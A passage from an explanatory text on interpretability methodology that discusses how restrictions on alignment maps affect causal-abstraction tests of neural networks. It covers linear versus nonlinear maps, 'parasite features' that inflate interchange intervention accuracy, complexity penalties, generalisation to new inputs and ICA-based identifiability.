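The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, and it is still common. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, define distributed alignment search with a small set of perpendicular directions. The Pythia results support this restriction, because linear maps mostly failed until the model had learned the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that nobody has yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although they count circular representations as linear.

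A study that allows only linear maps assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, so it can't test whether it does. It would also miss the encoding in the small recurrent networks that store position as magnitude. The intervention that worked on those networks was nonlinear but very narrow, which shows that there are options between linear maps and arbitrary ones. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that under superposition, where concepts outnumber dimensions, recovering the concepts takes a nonlinear method even if the network stores every one of them linearly.

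Linear maps can also produce false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, ask whether a test could show that the subject's gender controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

- *g* is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the later layers ignore it.
- *n* controls the verb. The model outputs "is" if *n* is negative and "are" if it is positive, and *n* is −0.5 for every singular subject.

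A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new coordinate (*g* + *n*)/√2. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises *n* from −0.5 to 0.5, which changes the verb from "is" to "are". Under the false hypothesis that the model uses "is" for men and "are" for women, the swap gives the predicted verb for every combination of base and source except when both sentences are about women. A test that only paired sentences about different genders would therefore give an IIA of 100% for a model that never uses gender to choose the verb.

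The rotation has combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, and report that distributed alignment search finds such features in practice, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A high IIA is therefore not enough evidence for an explanation even with linear maps, though a linear map can encode a far smaller look-up table than a deep nonlinear one.

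### Penalising complexity

Researchers could allow nonlinear maps but report how complex a map must be to reach a given IIA. The Pythia experiments suggest that this complexity is informative, because simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. A network that needs an eight-layer map before training and a one-layer map afterwards has presumably come closer to implementing the algorithm.

It is hard to decide how much added complexity a higher IIA justifies. Researchers have not agreed on whether a two-layer map with an IIA of 99% is better evidence than a linear one with 85%, and counting layers is only one way to measure complexity. A network might also use a complicated code, in which case a penalty on complexity would count against the correct map. Sutter and colleagues found it suggestive that the IIA of linear maps matched the model's own accuracy better, but they admit that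 they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Comparing the trained network with a random one of the same size avoids part of this problem. An eight-layer map scores about the same on both, so its score doesn't reflect training, while a linear map's scores on the two differ greatly. Random networks are an imperfect baseline, though, because the small Pythia models had a lower IIA after training than before. Training may have compressed their activations into fewer directions, making the relevant information harder for the map to extract.

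### Testing on new inputs

In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the nonlinear map failed on the random network but remained perfect on the trained one, where the linear map still did reasonably well. This is the clearest evidence that a nonlinear map can reveal something about a network, although it comes from one model and one algorithm.

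Geiger, Harding and Icard also make generalisation central, for philosophical reasons. They compare the theorem to an argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. They accept that a network matched by an unrestricted map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the output. But they think such a match explains little unless it helps to predict what the network will do in new cases. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by computing *L* and *R*, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

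The strength of such a test depends on what is new about the inputs. On the equality task, maps for random networks scored above 80% on new inputs. On indirect object identification, testing on new sentences was not enough unless the names were also new. Two networks can also agree on every tested input and behave differently on others, so generalisation is evidence for an explanation but can't guarantee it.

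### Choosing the map before the swaps

In all of these experiments, the researchers trained the map on the same kind of swap that they then used to score it. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids this by fixing the map in advance instead of learning it. It keeps some of the network's own activations as the variables, so the map can't act as a look-up table, but the explanation can only be a smaller version of the same network.

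Identifiability theory offers methods such as ICA, which choose coordinates from the distribution of the activations without using the algorithm, so a swap can fail. In the verb example, if *g* and *n* vary independently across texts and at most one of them is Gaussian, linear ICA recovers them separately. Swapping *g* alone then leaves the verb unchanged, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use gender to choose it.

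The ambiguity that remains after component-wise recovery does not matter here. Suppose one method returns *z*₁ and *z*₂, and another returns *z*₁³ and tanh *z*₂. Copying *z*₁³ from the source to the base has the same effect as copying *z*₁. A linear ambiguity is more serious, because copying one coordinate then generally changes several factors.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves a general version for concepts that occupy blocks of coordinates, such as the two coordinates of a circle. Any invertible change within each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks, as long as the researcher keeps track of which block belongs to which concept. Any other invertible change breaks at least one of these abstractions. For example, suppose two yes-or-no variables (*x*₁, *x*₂) are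 replaced with (*y*₁, *x*₂), where *y*₁ records whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ. Setting *x*₁ to "no" now means copying the current value of *x*₂ into *y*₁, so giving one coordinate a fixed value can no longer set *x*₁.

This approach depends on the recovery method's assumptions. If they are wrong, the coordinates may mix several concepts, and a swap could fail even though the network uses the concept. There is also little direct evidence so far. In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues transferred edits of whole blocks between independently trained additive autoencoders and found that the edits kept approximately their intended effects.
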